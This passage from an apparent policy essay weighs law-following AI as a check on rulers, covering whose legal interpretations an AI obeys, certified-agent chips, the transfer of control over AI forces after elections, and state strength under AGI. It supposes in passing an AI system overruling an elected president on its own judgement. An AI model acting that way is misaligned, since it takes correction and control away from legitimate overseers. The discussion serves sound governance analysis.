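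O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule out banning AI from some government work, but they are sceptical of a general ban because it would deny citizens better services and foreign rivals might not follow it. An AI that obeyed the constitution could give the public the benefits of automation while keeping one of the main protections that human officials provide.

The first difficulty is getting a machine to obey the law reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably obey a given set of constraints. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) adds that developers train advanced AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they can't insert a law as they would a rule in ordinary software.

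Existing laws may also be the wrong ones for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer who notices someone in the street does little damage, but a system that noticed everyone in every street could end private life. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.

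It is harder to decide whose reading of the law an AI system should follow. It could try to predict what a court would decide, but courts never consider many of the rules that bind a government. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. An AI system that accepted all of them would let the president decide what counted as an illegal order, but one that rejected them would overrule an elected president on its own judgement or its developer's.

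Leaving everything to judges would create another problem, because a single judge could change the behaviour of every machine in the government at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would make it harder for a ruler to win by capturing one court, but it would not help if he had appointed most of the judges.

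A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The act got the two-thirds majority it needed after the government had arrested or driven out many opposition members, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. A machine built to follow the law would have had to determine whether that vote was valid. If it treated the vote as valid, it would have enforced the dictatorship's laws more faithfully than many human officials did.

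Law-following AI would protect citizens best against a ruler who broke a good constitution, and much less against one who had time to rewrite it. It is still worth building, because a ruler who must change the law before his machines will help him has to act in public and usually needs other people's votes, so his opponents get a warning and some time to respond. But the proposal still depends on a coalition, since somebody has to stop him from ordering machines that don't follow the law.

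O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require governments to run AI agents only on chips that block uncertified agents. Whoever issued the certificates would then be as important as any general.

### A state strong enough to enforce the law

Citizens can lose their rights even when no ruler has too much power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers what would follow from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. The paper uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and one too weak to govern it.

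AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give the state far greater powers of surveillance and control. Or it could spread so quickly to companies and private groups that the state could no longer make them obey, and people stopped seeing the state as legitimate.

Emerson's theory deals mainly with the first danger, but the second matters for the same citizens. Black voters in Louisiana lost their rights partly because the federal government would not act against the state. A court order against an AI company would not protect citizens either if the government could not enforce it. Weakening every ruler as far as possible is therefore a poor way to protect the vote.

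Bullock and colleagues recommend combining AI with human oversight, using technology that protects privacy, and giving citizens new ways to take part in government. These proposals are sensible but general, and some will conflict. Human oversight slows a government down, and private companies may not accept the same delay.

Bullock and colleagues also give an example of how slowly a government can put a new tool to use. In one trial, a tax department's software identified sham companies, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for using the results.

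### When a ruler still needs votes

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats voting as an explicit means of control and people's usefulness as an implicit one, and argues that losing the second would weaken the first. This is plausible, because votes count when the soldiers and officials a ruler needs enforce the result. But the effect depends on which jobs are automated. A country could automate its factories and tax offices and its president could still leave office after losing, if the people who ran the elections were ones he could not replace and they would stop obeying him once he lost.

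The officials who enforce legal limits on a ruler must be able to refuse him safely. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than the margin by which Trump had lost the state. Raffensperger had been elected to his post, so Trump could not dismiss him, and he refused. An official whom Trump could have immediately replaced with another person or a computer program would have been a much weaker obstacle.

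Voters also need a real choice and some way of knowing what the government has done. A ruler who chose his opponents, or who could use AI to mislead most voters, would still need votes but would have to do little to get them. Even a fair election protects mainly the people whose votes might change the result. A minority whose votes no party needs has to rely on the courts and on other citizens' fear that they could be mistreated next.

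Where AI systems take over armed or police work, rulers still need votes only if control of those systems passes to the election winner without the loser's consent. An outgoing American president's term ends at noon on 20 January, and human soldiers no longer have to obey him after that. An AI system would have to be built to start following the new president's orders instead at the same moment, and someone other than the outgoing president would have to be able to check this beforehand.
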